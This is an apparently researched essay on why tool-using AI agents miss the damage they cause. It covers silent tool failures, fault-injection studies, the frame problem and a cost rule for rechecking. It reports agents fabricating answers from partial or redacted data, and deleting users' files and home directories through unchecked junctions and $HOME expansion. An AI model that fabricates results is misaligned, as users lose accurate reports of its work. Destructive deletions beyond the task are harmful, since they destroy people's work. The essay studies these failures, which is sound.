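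Other agents noticed a problem but misread it. They assumed their request was badly formed when a rule now forbade the action, or treated a permanent obstacle as a temporary glitch, so they corrected the wrong thing.

Some agents adapted sensibly and then stopped too soon. One moved resources to where they were needed but never checked whether the new allocation met the full demand, which it didn't. Hui and colleagues describe this as mistaking the success of a tool call for the success of the task. The agent in the Gemini case also seems to have treated each command as successful once it had run.

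Hui and colleagues also tried to train the habit out of a small model, Qwen-3-4B, which initially scored 10.57 percent. Training on example runs from changing environments raised its score to 23.10 percent. They then had a language model edit the examples so that the agent worked out the cause of a failure before retrying, refreshed its view of the environment after a change, and checked the final result. Training on the edited examples raised the score only slightly, to 25.11 percent, but cut the average number of tool calls per task from 32.70 to 15.30, apparently because an agent that looks again after a surprise makes far fewer calls for plans that can no longer work.

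## Tool results that are wrong without an error message

A loud failure is a tool call that goes wrong and returns an explicit error, such as "permission denied". In a silent failure, the call returns something that looks like an ordinary result. Suppose the shop's agent had searched the code for `customers_tmp` before dropping the table. If the search tool had skipped the folder with the nightly jobs and reported "no matches", the agent would still have concluded that nothing used the table.

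An agent can handle a reported failure by reading the error message. It can catch a wrong result that comes without an error message only by comparing the result with something it already knows or expects. Such results therefore help show whether agents respond to what a tool returns or only to error messages.

Real services can fairly easily return wrong results without an error message. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs query a service, with requests that contained plausible mistakes. Eleven responded to at least one of these requests with a success code and a wrong or incomplete result. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, ignored a misnamed filter and reported 2,921,148 matches instead of 4,225. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), an automatic detector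 flagged 0.80 percent of recorded responses that real services had marked as successful.

### Injecting a fault into a working task

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, used simulated environments from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. They include a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading interface. Kraishan wrapped the tools in a fault-injection layer, software that passes the agent's calls to the environment but can make a chosen call fail. The layer can inject four faults:

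- **Timeout:** the call returns an error saying that it took too long.
- **Missing tool:** the tool disappears, and the call returns a message that it is unavailable.
- **Schema drift:** the call returns an unknown-argument error, as if someone had renamed a parameter.
- **Silent corruption:** the call succeeds, but the layer alters the result before the agent sees it. A number might move by 20 to 60 percent, or a list might lose an item.

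Each fault fires once per run. Six models attempted each of 24 tasks twice under each fault and twice with no fault, for 1,440 runs. Two of the models then repeated everything with an extra line in the prompt, for a total of 1,920 runs. In some runs the agent never called the affected tool, so the fault never fired. Kraishan left these out and analysed the other 1,694.

To measure detection, Kraishan gave a separate language model one tool call, its result and what the agent said next, and asked it whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This judge was not told whether there was a fault. It also judged a call from the middle of each fault-free run. Kraishan coded a sample of 92 runs by hand and agreed with the judge on 85.9 percent of them (a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

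| What happened to the call | Runs | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% |
| Schema drift | 284 | 91.2% |
| Silent corruption | 374 | 58.8% |
| Nothing wrong | 306 | 26.8% |

Agents detected the three loud faults 91.3 percent of the time overall. They noticed each almost equally often, even though the faults call for quite different responses. They noticed corruption less often, and timing doesn't explain the difference, since timeouts and corruption both typically occurred at the second step.

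Agents flagged corrupted results more than twice as often as sound ones, so Kraishan's conclusion that they respond to the error channel rather than to the content of a result is a little too strong. Some corruptions also give the agent very little evidence that anything is wrong. A fuel level above the tank's capacity is impossible, but an agent seeing an account's balance for the first time can't tell that it is 30 percent too high. The 58.8 percent figure therefore reflects both how noticeable the corruptions were and how attentive the agents were.

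### Allowing for false alarms

The 26.8 percent is a false-alarm rate. It excludes fault-free runs in which the environment returned a genuine error, such as a failed login; agents correctly flagged 90 percent of those. If agents flag roughly a quarter of sound results, some of their complaints about corrupted results probably had nothing to do with the corruption.

Subtracting the baseline leaves 32.0 percentage points for silent corruption and 64.5 for loud failures. This probably understates detection, because an agent that would have complained anyway may also have noticed the fault. Let *p* be the rate at which agents flag faulty results, *f* the false-alarm rate and *d* the share of faults that they really notice. Then:

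```
p = d + (1 − d) × f
d = (p − f) / (1 − f)
```

For silent corruption, *d* is (0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268), or about 44 percent. For loud failures it is about 88 percent.

The formula assumes that false alarms are as common in faulty runs as in fault-free ones, and that they are independent of whether the agent notices the fault. Independence is doubtful, because a model prone to false alarms probably also notices more real faults. Real detection of silent corruption would be 58.8 percent if every false alarm came in a run where the agent also noticed the fault, and 32.0 percent if none did. Equal rates are also doubtful, because the judge looked at the middle of the fault-free runs but usually at an earlier call in the corrupted ones.

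False alarms matter because most tool results are correct. Suppose 10 results in 1,000 are silently wrong, which is close to the rate at which the detector in *Outcome Monitors* fired. At Kraishan's rates, an agent would flag about 6 of those 10 and about 265 of the 990 correct results. Only about 2 percent of its flags would be right, and a user who saw them all would soon stop reading them.

### Why partial data misleads more than a denial

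Kraishan measured whether the agent comments on a bad result. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) examined the agent's final answer instead. Their agents worked with real files, small databases, a local web server and a restricted shell. The 30 tasks had known answers, and each could be solved another way if a tool failed. Four agents did 2,100 runs, each with one of nine faults.

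A judge compared each run's final answer with the truth. Overall, 45.6 percent of runs were correct, 37.1 percent were honest failures (the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result) and 17.3 percent were fabrications (the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value).

The fabrication rate was 38.3 percent when a tool returned only part of the data and 15.3 percent when the operating system denied access to a file. When access was denied, 78.1 percent of runs ended in honest failure. In one partial-data run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the true $48,750.

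The agent correctly summed the rows it had, but described the result as the total for all the rows. "Fabricate" is a slightly unfair word for this, since the agent invented nothing, but the effect on the person reading the answer is the same as if it had.

Partial-data faults might also have occurred in harder tasks or with different tools, so Kaynar and colleagues kept the faulty call the same and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2 percent of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8 percent with a valid but empty result and 16.0 percent with an explicit denial. They reached the correct answer in 42.0 percent of runs with partial data and 60.5 percent with a denial. A denial gives an agent a reason to look for another route, whereas partial data looks sufficient to finish the task.

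Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and then builds on it. When data came back partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91 percent of runs. This is evidence against the idea that agents invent answers because many attempts have failed. It is unclear whether more retries would have helped. Mazumder and Lia (2026) used *AgentCheck*, a tool that replays agent runs with injected faults. They found that retrying raised their weakest agent's success after timeouts from as low as 30 percent to 100 percent, but no remedy they tried helped much with out-of-date data.

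A supervising model often missed the same problem. When Kaynar and colleagues added a stronger model to monitor and correct the agent, fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent overall, but only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent on partial data. The monitor stepped in only after an error had appeared, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs.

A model can fail to flag a plainly unusable tool result if the result is labeled a success. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that it could get only from a tool, and made sure the tool never supplied them. When the tool returned an error status, the model never made up a value or a false excuse. When the status was "ok" but the value had been replaced with "[REDACTED]", the model made up a value or a false excuse, or passed on the placeholder as the answer, in 45.3 percent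 of cases.

### Do reasoning models notice less?

Kraishan's six models were a reasoning model and an ordinary one from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. The reasoning models treated a fault as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary ones, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both kinds were about equally likely to finish in the same state as in a fault-free run.

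Most of the difference in detection comes from Qwen, where it is 16.6 points. The DeepSeek difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the Claude difference is statistically significant in one analysis but not in another.

Kraishan's measure depends on what the agent wrote, so if a reasoning model spots a bad value and changes its plan without commenting, the measure counts the fault as missed. That alone could make reasoning models appear to notice less while acting more, so it is too early to conclude that reasoning makes agents less observant.

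In studies that grade the final answer, by contrast, agents made fewer errors when they reasoned first. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning in writing before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), Yang, Song and colleagues planted plausible wrong answers in search results. The smaller of two Qwen models repeated them in 81.9 percent of runs without extended reasoning and 63.1 percent with it. The larger model improved by a similar amount.

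Yang and colleagues also read the Qwen models' reasoning in runs where a code tool returned a wrong number and the model gave that number as its answer. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 percent of these runs, and in most of the runs it also contained the correct value. By any ordinary standard, these models had noticed the fault, but they still gave the user the wrong number.

### When a warning helps

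Kraishan's study used an extra prompt line to instruct two Claude models to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. The instruction had no measurable effect. The detection rate rose by 0.6 percentage points for the ordinary model and 2.5 for the reasoning model, both within chance. For silent corruption alone, the rate fell from 60.6 to 59.6 percent.

In an older experiment with a more encouraging result, Sun, Min and colleagues (*Tools Fail*, 2024) gave models 300 arithmetic problems together with the output of a broken calculator. The models tended to trust the calculator too much, and often copied its wrong answer with an invented justification. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, a short warning that the tool could be wrong, with a request to check its output, raised the model's accuracy from 46 to 81 percent. Stronger models had less room to improve,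 with GPT-4 rising from 86 to 89 percent and Gemini 1.5 from 93 to 95.

Kraishan suggests that the setting explains the difference, because the earlier models judged a single output on request, while the agents had to notice an anomaly during a task. That may be part of it, but prompts can help there too. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks that needed several tools, one of which returned a wrong value on its first call. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.75 percent of these tasks with an ordinary prompt and 43.25 percent with one that warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 5.75 to 27.75 percent, but MiniMax-M2.7 didn't improve. The longer prompt gave much more help than Kraishan's single line, so the two results don't conflict.

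It probably matters more whether the model has anything to check the result against. A model can redo a sum, and it can recognise that a stock count of minus four is impossible. Dip and colleagues tested agents on faults without such clues, such as a service that ignored a filter and returned a believable count without the underlying records. Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0 percent of runs, and a checklist modelled on Sun and colleagues' reduced this only to 72.3 percent. Kaynar and colleagues found that an instruction to be honest reduced fabrication when the tool returned an error, but not when the data was partial.

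An agent could still have detected the ignored filter by running more queries. The counts of London customers who ordered this year and those who didn't must add up to the total number of London customers. If the service ignores the condition about orders, it returns the full London count for both queries, and the sum is double the correct total.

Dip and colleagues had the harness run checks of this kind and warn the agent when a count failed. The open models still gave a wrong count in 70.1 percent of runs. When the prompt also told the models that they could answer "cannot be determined", the figure fell to 18.2 percent. Much of what looks like a failure to notice may therefore be a reluctance to finish without a number. Allowing that answer had no effect without the evidence from the check.

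GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, gave a wrong count in 89.4 percent of runs with no check, more than the average for the open models. But the warning helped it much more than it helped the open models, and on its own cut its rate of wrong answers to 11.3 percent.

Making agents more suspicious can make them less accurate when their tools work correctly. When Dip and colleagues told three GPT-5.6 models to run the consistency check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5 percent, but accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1 to 20.4 percent, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer. Sun and colleagues found that warnings pushed smaller models toward rejecting correct outputs. Models can also trust themselves too much even when they haven't been warned about their tools. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) found that, for every model and dataset tested, at least 15 percent of the errors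 on mathematics problems came from ignoring a correct tool result.

### A false report is not the same as damage

The experiments by Kraishan and by Kaynar and colleagues change the information the agent receives or its access to a tool, but the agent doesn't damage anything in either study. Silent corruption in Kraishan's study changes only the returned value and leaves the environment as a successful call would have left it. When a tool in Kaynar and colleagues' study returns half a table, the table itself is still complete.

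In the shop's case, by contrast, the line `DROP TABLE` accurately reported a harmful action. An agent that checked every result for errors would have found nothing wrong with it, so the 58.8 percent figure doesn't measure the chance that an agent would notice the missing table.

The studies are more relevant to what happens if the agent later reads the label job's log. It could easily accept "0 labels printed", as many of Kraishan's agents accepted corrupted values, but it would probably be more likely to notice the problem if a line began with `ERROR`. However, the experiments give the agent the bad result directly, in reply to a call it has just made, so they don't test whether it would open the log or connect an error there with its own earlier deletion.

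A silent failure can also lead to damage, as when a search wrongly returns "no matches" and the agent concludes that a table is safe to delete. Kraishan's runs show little sign of this. After silent corruption, 60.4 percent of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run, compared with 63.3 percent when both runs were fault-free. Kraishan's explanation is that a wrong value the agent only reads affects what it reports, not what it does to the environment. That would be less reassuring in a task where the agent reads a value to decide what to delete.

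## Deciding what to recheck: the frame problem

On a real machine, an agent can't reread everything that each command might have affected. The shop's server might hold 200,000 files, a few dozen database tables and several running services, and the agent would have to start again after its next command. It has to check a few things and assume the rest are undamaged, so whether it notices damage depends a good deal on which things it checks.

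Researchers met a version of this difficulty, called the frame problem, in the 1960s, when they tried to describe the effects of actions in logic. They could state what an action changed fairly easily, but stating everything it left unchanged took far more work.

### What an action leaves alone

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described actions in a notation called the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the world at one moment, and each action leads from one situation to another. In one example, they tried to prove that a person could start a phone conversation by looking up a number and dialling it. To complete the proof, they had to assume that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, because their other axioms didn't rule out losing it.

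The assumption that an action leaves a particular property unchanged is called a frame axiom. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a full description needs many frame axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* puts the number at almost M × N for M actions and N properties.

A toy file system shows where the number comes from. It has four commands and records four properties of each file:

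| Command | Contents | Location | Permissions | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `edit` | changes | same | same | same |
| `mv` (move) | same | changes | same | same |
| `chmod` (set permissions) | same | same | changes | same |
| `chown` (set owner) | same | same | same | changes |

Four statements describe the effects. Each of the twelve cells marked "same" needs a frame axiom, such as "moving a file leaves every file's permissions as they were." Another four axioms cover the files a command isn't aimed at, such as "moving one file doesn't move the rest." That makes 16 frame axioms for four effects. With 40 commands and 25 properties there would be about 1,000, and every new command would add another 25.

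The logician can cover every file with one axiom, but an agent that checks by looking has to look at each file separately. On the shop's server, checking four properties of each of 200,000 files would mean confirming 800,000 facts after every command.

### Assuming that nothing else changed

People assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Philosophers call this default the common sense law of inertia. Someone who hears that a chair was moved will conclude that its colour is the same, but should drop that conclusion on learning that the chair was moved into a pot of paint. Classical logic can't express this default, because in classical logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion.

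Researchers therefore built logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn, but these produced unexpected results. In the Yale shooting problem, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a turkey. A logic that only minimizes the number of changes allows either that the turkey dies or that the gun unloads itself without cause during the wait and the turkey survives.

Programs that make plans took a more direct route. STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971, describes an action by what it requires, what it makes false and what it makes true:

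```
move(file, from, to)
  requires:     file is in from; to exists
  makes false:  file is in from
  makes true:   file is in to
```

Every fact that the description doesn't mention carries over to the next state. In 1991 Ray Reiter achieved much the same in ordinary logic by writing one axiom for each property F, instead of one for each pair of an action and a property:

```
F holds after action a  ⇔  a makes F true,
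                           or F held before and a does not make F false
```

In the toy file system, a file is in a folder after a command if the command moved it there, or if it was already there and the command didn't move it out. Four axioms of this form replace the 16 frame axioms and the four effect statements. In the larger system, 25 would replace about 1,000, though each command would also need an axiom stating when it can run.

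This saving depends on the axiom for F listing every way F can change. That is easy in a toy world, but on the shop's server whoever writes the axiom would have to know, among other things, that dropping `customers_tmp` stops the labels.

A language-model agent assumes by default that what it saw earlier is still true, although nobody designed it to. A directory listing from an hour ago stays the same in its context even if the directory has since changed. This resembles what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which a program updates the facts it knows an action has changed and leaves the rest as they were.

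### Side effects and hidden conditions

The default is weakest where an action has indirect effects. Accounting for these effects is called the ramification problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and updates the cup's location. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. In the shop, a STRIPS description of `DROP TABLE` would mark "the table exists" as false but leave "the label job works" marked as true. Only someone who knew about the job could add it to the description.

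The qualification problem concerns what must be true for an action to work. McCarthy's example was crossing a river by rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and compatible, and the list can always be extended. The command `mkdir` likewise needs a valid path, free disk space, write permission and a harness that lets the agent work outside its project folder. In the Gemini CLI case, at least one of these conditions may have failed.

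Language models make mistakes that look much like these. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 descriptions of toy worlds with blocks, crates and trucks, followed by sequences of up to 19 actions, and asked what was true at the end. When they sorted the wrong answers, they found errors related to all three classical problems:

- **Frame:** an action sometimes altered objects it had nothing to do with, or failed to alter the ones it should have.
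- **Ramification:** a model moved a block off another block and onto the table, but didn't register that the block underneath was now clear.
- **Qualification:** a model overlooked that an action's preconditions already held, or invented extra ones and declared the action impossible.

The match is suggestive but loose. Wu and Liu don't count how often each error occurred. In their own method, the prompt listed each action's preconditions, so a model that invented more was failing to follow the description it had. The classical difficulty is that nobody can write a complete description. The models date from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. The study still shows that a model can mispredict the result of an action even when it has all the rules and no misleading tool results.

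ProRAC, the method that Wu and Liu propose, has the model carry out one action at a time and write out the state of every object after each. In one domain, this raised GPT-4o's score on questions about effects from 45.5 to 91.3 percent. But in another, whose description lists every connection between locations, GPT-4o's score on tracking the whole state fell from 80 to 53.3 percent. Wu and Liu suspect that the long description made updating harder. Writing out every object's state avoids relying on the default of inertia, the assumption that things stay the same unless an action changes them, but it is practical only when there are few objects, such as a dozen blocks, and not with 200,000 files.

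### Knowing what is relevant

Philosophers saw a larger difficulty behind the logical one. Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs about the world can update them when it acts so that they stay roughly accurate. Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs the robot should reconsider once it has started to act. He compared this to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking."

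To reconsider only the relevant beliefs, the robot has to work out which ones are relevant, and that depends on its task. If it is making tea, it needs to know that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the bare shelf where the cup stood matters more. A programmer could write rules about which facts matter in which context, but the robot would then have to recognize the context, which again means picking out the relevant features. Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to an endless regress. Fodor thought that what might turn out to matter could not be limited in advance.

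An agent with fast search still has to work out what to search for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every page mentioning both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, but that it is a mystery how a reasoner would work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task in the first place. The shop's agent could have found the label job with one search for `customers_tmp`, but it didn't think to run one.

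Another reply is that people overlook consequences too, so a machine with limited time only needs to do about as well as people do. Fodor accepted that human thinking has limits but objected that this doesn't show where to set the machine's limits.

Logicians can fairly say that they have solved the technical frame problem, which is how to state briefly what an action doesn't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it more or less solved. Reiter's axioms do this once somebody has supplied the list of what affects what, but they don't help find that list. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, regards the philosophers' objections as only superficially related to the original technical problem. That is a reasonable complaint about the shared name, but it doesn't answer the objections.

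Dennett and Fodor had in mind programs that store their beliefs as explicit sentences. A language model instead learns from a large body of text, including a great deal about how systems break. If asked what might go wrong after someone drops a database table, a current model would very probably mention scheduled jobs. Earlier programs lacked this sense of relevance, and it somewhat weakens Fodor's argument. But it doesn't include which jobs a particular organization runs, and it helps only if something prompts the agent to consider what might go wrong.

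### A rule for rechecking

Economics suggests where to stop. Looking has a cost and a possible benefit, and an agent should look when the expected benefit is larger:

```
recheck if  p × L > c

p = the chance that the item has changed
L = the loss that finding out now would avert
c = the cost of looking
```

Suppose that one afternoon the shop's agent drops `customers_tmp` and estimates a 2 percent chance that this has broken something. If it finds the problem before two in the morning, someone can restore the table and prevent a day of late parcels, which would cost the owner $1,500. Searching the code and listing the scheduled jobs costs five cents in computing. The expected benefit of checking is 0.02 × $1,500 = $30, so the agent should check.

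The agent could also check whether the migration damaged the shop's product photos. Comparing them with a backup costs $2 and could avert a loss of $1,000, but the chance of damage is perhaps one in a million. The expected benefit is a tenth of a cent, so the agent should skip the check.

L is the loss that an early discovery would avert, which may be much smaller than the total loss. By the next morning the labels have already failed to print, so discovering the problem then saves only part of the $1,500. If an action is irreversible, discovering the damage afterwards may save nothing, in which case only a check made before the action is worthwhile.

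One check can also cover many items, in which case the agent should add up p × L for all of them. Git, a program that keeps the history of a project's files, can list every tracked file that has changed since the last saved version. Suppose a project has 10,000 files, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an unwanted change that would cost $50. The expected benefit of checking one file is 0.005 cents, too little to justify a check that costs one cent. The expected benefit of checking all of them is 50 cents, so the agent should use Git to list the changed files.

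Broad checks partly address the worry about relevance. The shop's agent can't estimate the chance that it has broken the label job, because it doesn't know the job exists, but it can estimate the chance that something uses the table. It can then check by searching for the table's name, without first listing what might use it.

### When the estimate is wrong

The rule is only as reliable as the agent's estimate of p. Suppose the agent treats the ending `_tmp` as near-proof that nobody needs the table, and puts the chance of breakage at one in 100,000. The expected benefit of a search falls to 1.5 cents, less than the five cents it costs, so the agent skips it. If one in ten tables with such names is still in use, the search was worth $150. The agent applied the rule correctly but made the wrong decision because its estimate was 10,000 times too low.

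The agent bases its estimate on what it believes about the system, so the false belief that led it to drop the table also makes a check look pointless. An agent that thought the table was probably in use wouldn't have dropped it. The estimate therefore tends to be lowest when the agent has made a mistake, and an agent following a seemingly cautious rule can end up relying on whatever it already believes.

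Looking is worth its cost when the chance of being wrong exceeds c / L, a threshold that doesn't depend on p. For the table, it is $0.05 / $1,500, or one in 30,000. Skipping the check therefore makes sense only if the agent would expect to be wrong less than once in 30,000 such deletions. With only a name to go on, it plainly isn't that sure.

The estimate can also be based on a record of how often deletions in general have had unexpected results, or on a tool developer's declaration that a tool can destroy data, rather than on the agent's view of the case at hand. Such an estimate is cruder, but the agent's mistake about this particular table can't lower it.

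### Links that led out of the folder

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer in 103 seconds. The fullest account, Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026), relies on the developer's own analysis, with no independent confirmation of the scale. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the developer's Reddit post has since disappeared.

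The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to remove the old copy first. The old copy contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder somewhere else on the disk. The script followed the junctions and deleted the live project they led to, instead of deleting the junctions themselves.

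According to its log, the script deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the mirror. The rest, about 87 percent, were outside the folder the agent meant to clear. They included the `.git` folder, where Git keeps the project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server.

In frame-problem terms, the agent relied on an axiom such as "deleting everything inside folder A leaves folder B as it was." This holds for ordinary folders but fails when A contains a junction to B. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* likewise attributes the loss to the agent treating the links as actual folders. An agent with that belief would see almost no risk to the live project and no reason to check it.

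The reversed rule would have caught this. Windows can list all the links in a folder with one command, `dir /AL /S`, which costs perhaps a cent to run. If the project represented $10,000 of work, the check would have been worth running if the chance of losing that work was above one in a million. Any careful administrator would have put the chance higher than that, because copies often share folders with the original through links.

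Antipov reports that the agent noticed the damage after the script finished and told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, adds that it apologized. All five links between damage and disclosure held, unlike in the case of the shop's agent. It is unclear what alerted the agent, but its script's log would have been a strong hint, since it recorded more than seven times as many deletions as the mirror had files. The agent needed to check before running the script. Noticing afterward could avert little, because the script had also wrecked the local history that might have undone the damage.

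### The wrong home directory

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in Codex because of a different error. `HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that a shell passes to the programs it starts. It normally holds the path of the user's home directory, which contains their documents, settings and often all their projects. The shell replaces `$HOME` in a command with that path.

Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explaining how Codex came to delete home directories. In the handful of cases OpenAI investigated, the deletions most commonly happened when Codex had full access to the computer, with no sandbox (a restricted area that limits what commands can touch) and no automatic review of its commands. The model tried to redefine `$HOME` to point to a temporary directory, then mistakenly deleted the real home directory.

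Sottiaux doesn't spell out how the two got mixed up, but shells make it easy. Consider this invented command:

```
bash -c "HOME=/tmp/scratch; rm -rf $HOME"
```

The command deletes the owner's home folder, although it appears to set `HOME` to a scratch folder and delete only that. The text passed to the second shell is in double quotes, so the first shell replaces `$HOME` with its current value before starting the second, which then runs `rm -rf /Users/owner`. With single quotes, the command would have deleted only the scratch folder. A similar accident can happen if the agent sets the variable in one tool call and deletes the folder in the next, and the harness starts a fresh shell for each call.

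The best-known case fits this pattern. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that on 10 July a GPT-5.6 Sol agent was doing a cleanup task for the investor Matt Shumer. A sub-agent that was supposed to be reviewing the work reportedly expanded `$HOME` wrongly and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. Shumer stopped it himself after it had deleted most of the files in his home directory.

This is closer to the qualification problem. Setting a variable affects a later command only if that command runs in the same shell, or in one that inherits the new value, and only if the shell fills in the variable after the change. The agent relied on conditions like these without confirming them. It could have checked them easily by replacing `rm -rf` with `echo` and leaving the rest of the line unchanged, which would have made the invented command print `/Users/owner`. But an agent that has just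 written the assignment is unlikely to doubt it, so its estimate of p would again have been close to zero. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* describes OpenAI's response as new documentation, a push toward safer permission modes and extra safeguards. This response doesn't depend on the agent estimating p well.

The agent in the `$HOME` cases and the shop's agent both thought they were deleting something temporary. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports another example from August, in which the model mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. We can't tell from incident reports how often this belief is wrong, but it is especially harmful to the recheck rule because it lowers both numbers on the left-hand side. If the folder is disposable, a mistake seems both unlikely and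 harmless. To get a safe value for L before a deletion, an agent should ask what the loss would be if the path held the user's only copy.

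## Reflection without a new observation

After an agent changes something, it can look at the result or think again about what it did. Thinking again takes little compute, and developers often prompt agents to do it. After running `DROP TABLE`, the shop's agent could have reread its script and asked itself whether it had broken anything. But it would have read nothing new, so there is a good argument that it couldn't have learned anything new about the database.

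### Why thinking again adds no information

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What a model writes when it reflects depends only on its context, its weights (the numbers that training fixed) and chance, since most systems choose each word partly at random.
2. Whatever the context and the weights contain about the environment got there earlier, through training, the user's instructions or an observation.
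3. The random choices have no connection with the environment. They don't depend on whether a label job reads the table.
4. A reflection therefore can't contain information about the environment that the context and the weights lack.

The conclusion follows by a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If W is the actual state of the environment, C is the context together with the weights, and R is the reflection, then:

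```
I(R; W) ≤ I(C; W)
```

Processing can preserve or lose the information that data contains about the world, but it can't add any. Sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate may make the digits easier to read, but it can't recover digits that the camera never captured.

The argument applies only to the thinking itself. If reflection leads the agent to run a command, the command's output is a new observation that the agent can learn from.

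### What a success message is worth

Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to move 300 invoices into an archive folder, and the agent runs this:

```
for f in invoices/*.pdf; do mv "$f" /archive/2025; done
echo "Archive complete"
```

The agent sees "Archive complete" whether or not the folder `/archive/2025` exists. If it exists, all 300 invoices go into it. If it doesn't, each invoice overwrites the one before, as in Gupta's account of the Gemini CLI loss, and only the last survives.

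Say that the folder is missing in 5 percent of such jobs. Bayes' rule gives the chance of damage once the agent has read the message:

```
P(damage | message) = (0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.05
```

The two 1s are the chances of seeing the message with and without damage. Because they are equal, the message doesn't change the chance of damage. An hour of deliberation doesn't change it either. The agent reads the same context whether or not it caused damage, so it is equally likely to reach any given conclusion either way, and the chance of damage stays at 5 percent.

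The command `ls /archive/2025` prints 300 file names if the move worked and a single line if it didn't, so once it has run, the chance of damage is either zero or 100 percent.

Deliberation can even make the agent's estimate worse. Suppose one in ten damaged runs crashes before printing the message. The message is then weak evidence against damage, and seeing it lowers the chance of damage from 5 to 4.5 percent. An agent that counted the message as fresh evidence at each reading would reach 1.8 percent after ten readings, although only the first gave it any new information.

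### Evidence the agent has not used

The best objection is that a context can contain much more than the model has worked out from it. The data-processing inequality describes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in code. By the standard measure, it contains as much information as the plain text, because an observer with enough computing power could decrypt it, but other observers can't use it until someone decrypts it. The paper proposes a measure of information that accounts for what the observer can compute, and by that measure processing can create usable information.

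*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar case with AlphaZero, which discovered much chess strategy by playing in a closed environment. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) recounts how an eminent physicist demanded to know how computation could increase information when Shannon's theory rules it out. The paper's answer is that any increase is relative to whoever uses the result.

An agent that reflects without a new observation often still has something to find in its context, because the context can be long and some facts follow only from combining lines that are far apart. In SABench, agents made unauthorized writes even though their context contained all the information they needed.

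*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) measured how much information an agent can extract from its context by reasoning. The agents worked in a small file system with three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. The task was to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one, and to leave the report locked. The opening message listed which files were locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switched the lock on a random file and announced which file, but not whether it was now locked. The agent could always work this out from the full history, which stayed in its prompt.

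The violation rate is the share of attempts to move or delete a file that were aimed at a locked one. Mouseli and Moayedi ran 500 episodes per condition with the first model and 300 with the second:

| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Reasoning before each command, earlier reasoning deleted | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning before each command, earlier reasoning kept | 1.4% | 3.4% |

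Qwen3-8B ran `stat`, the command that reports whether a file is locked, about three times per episode without reasoning and about one and a half times with it, so the agents' success did not come from checking more often.

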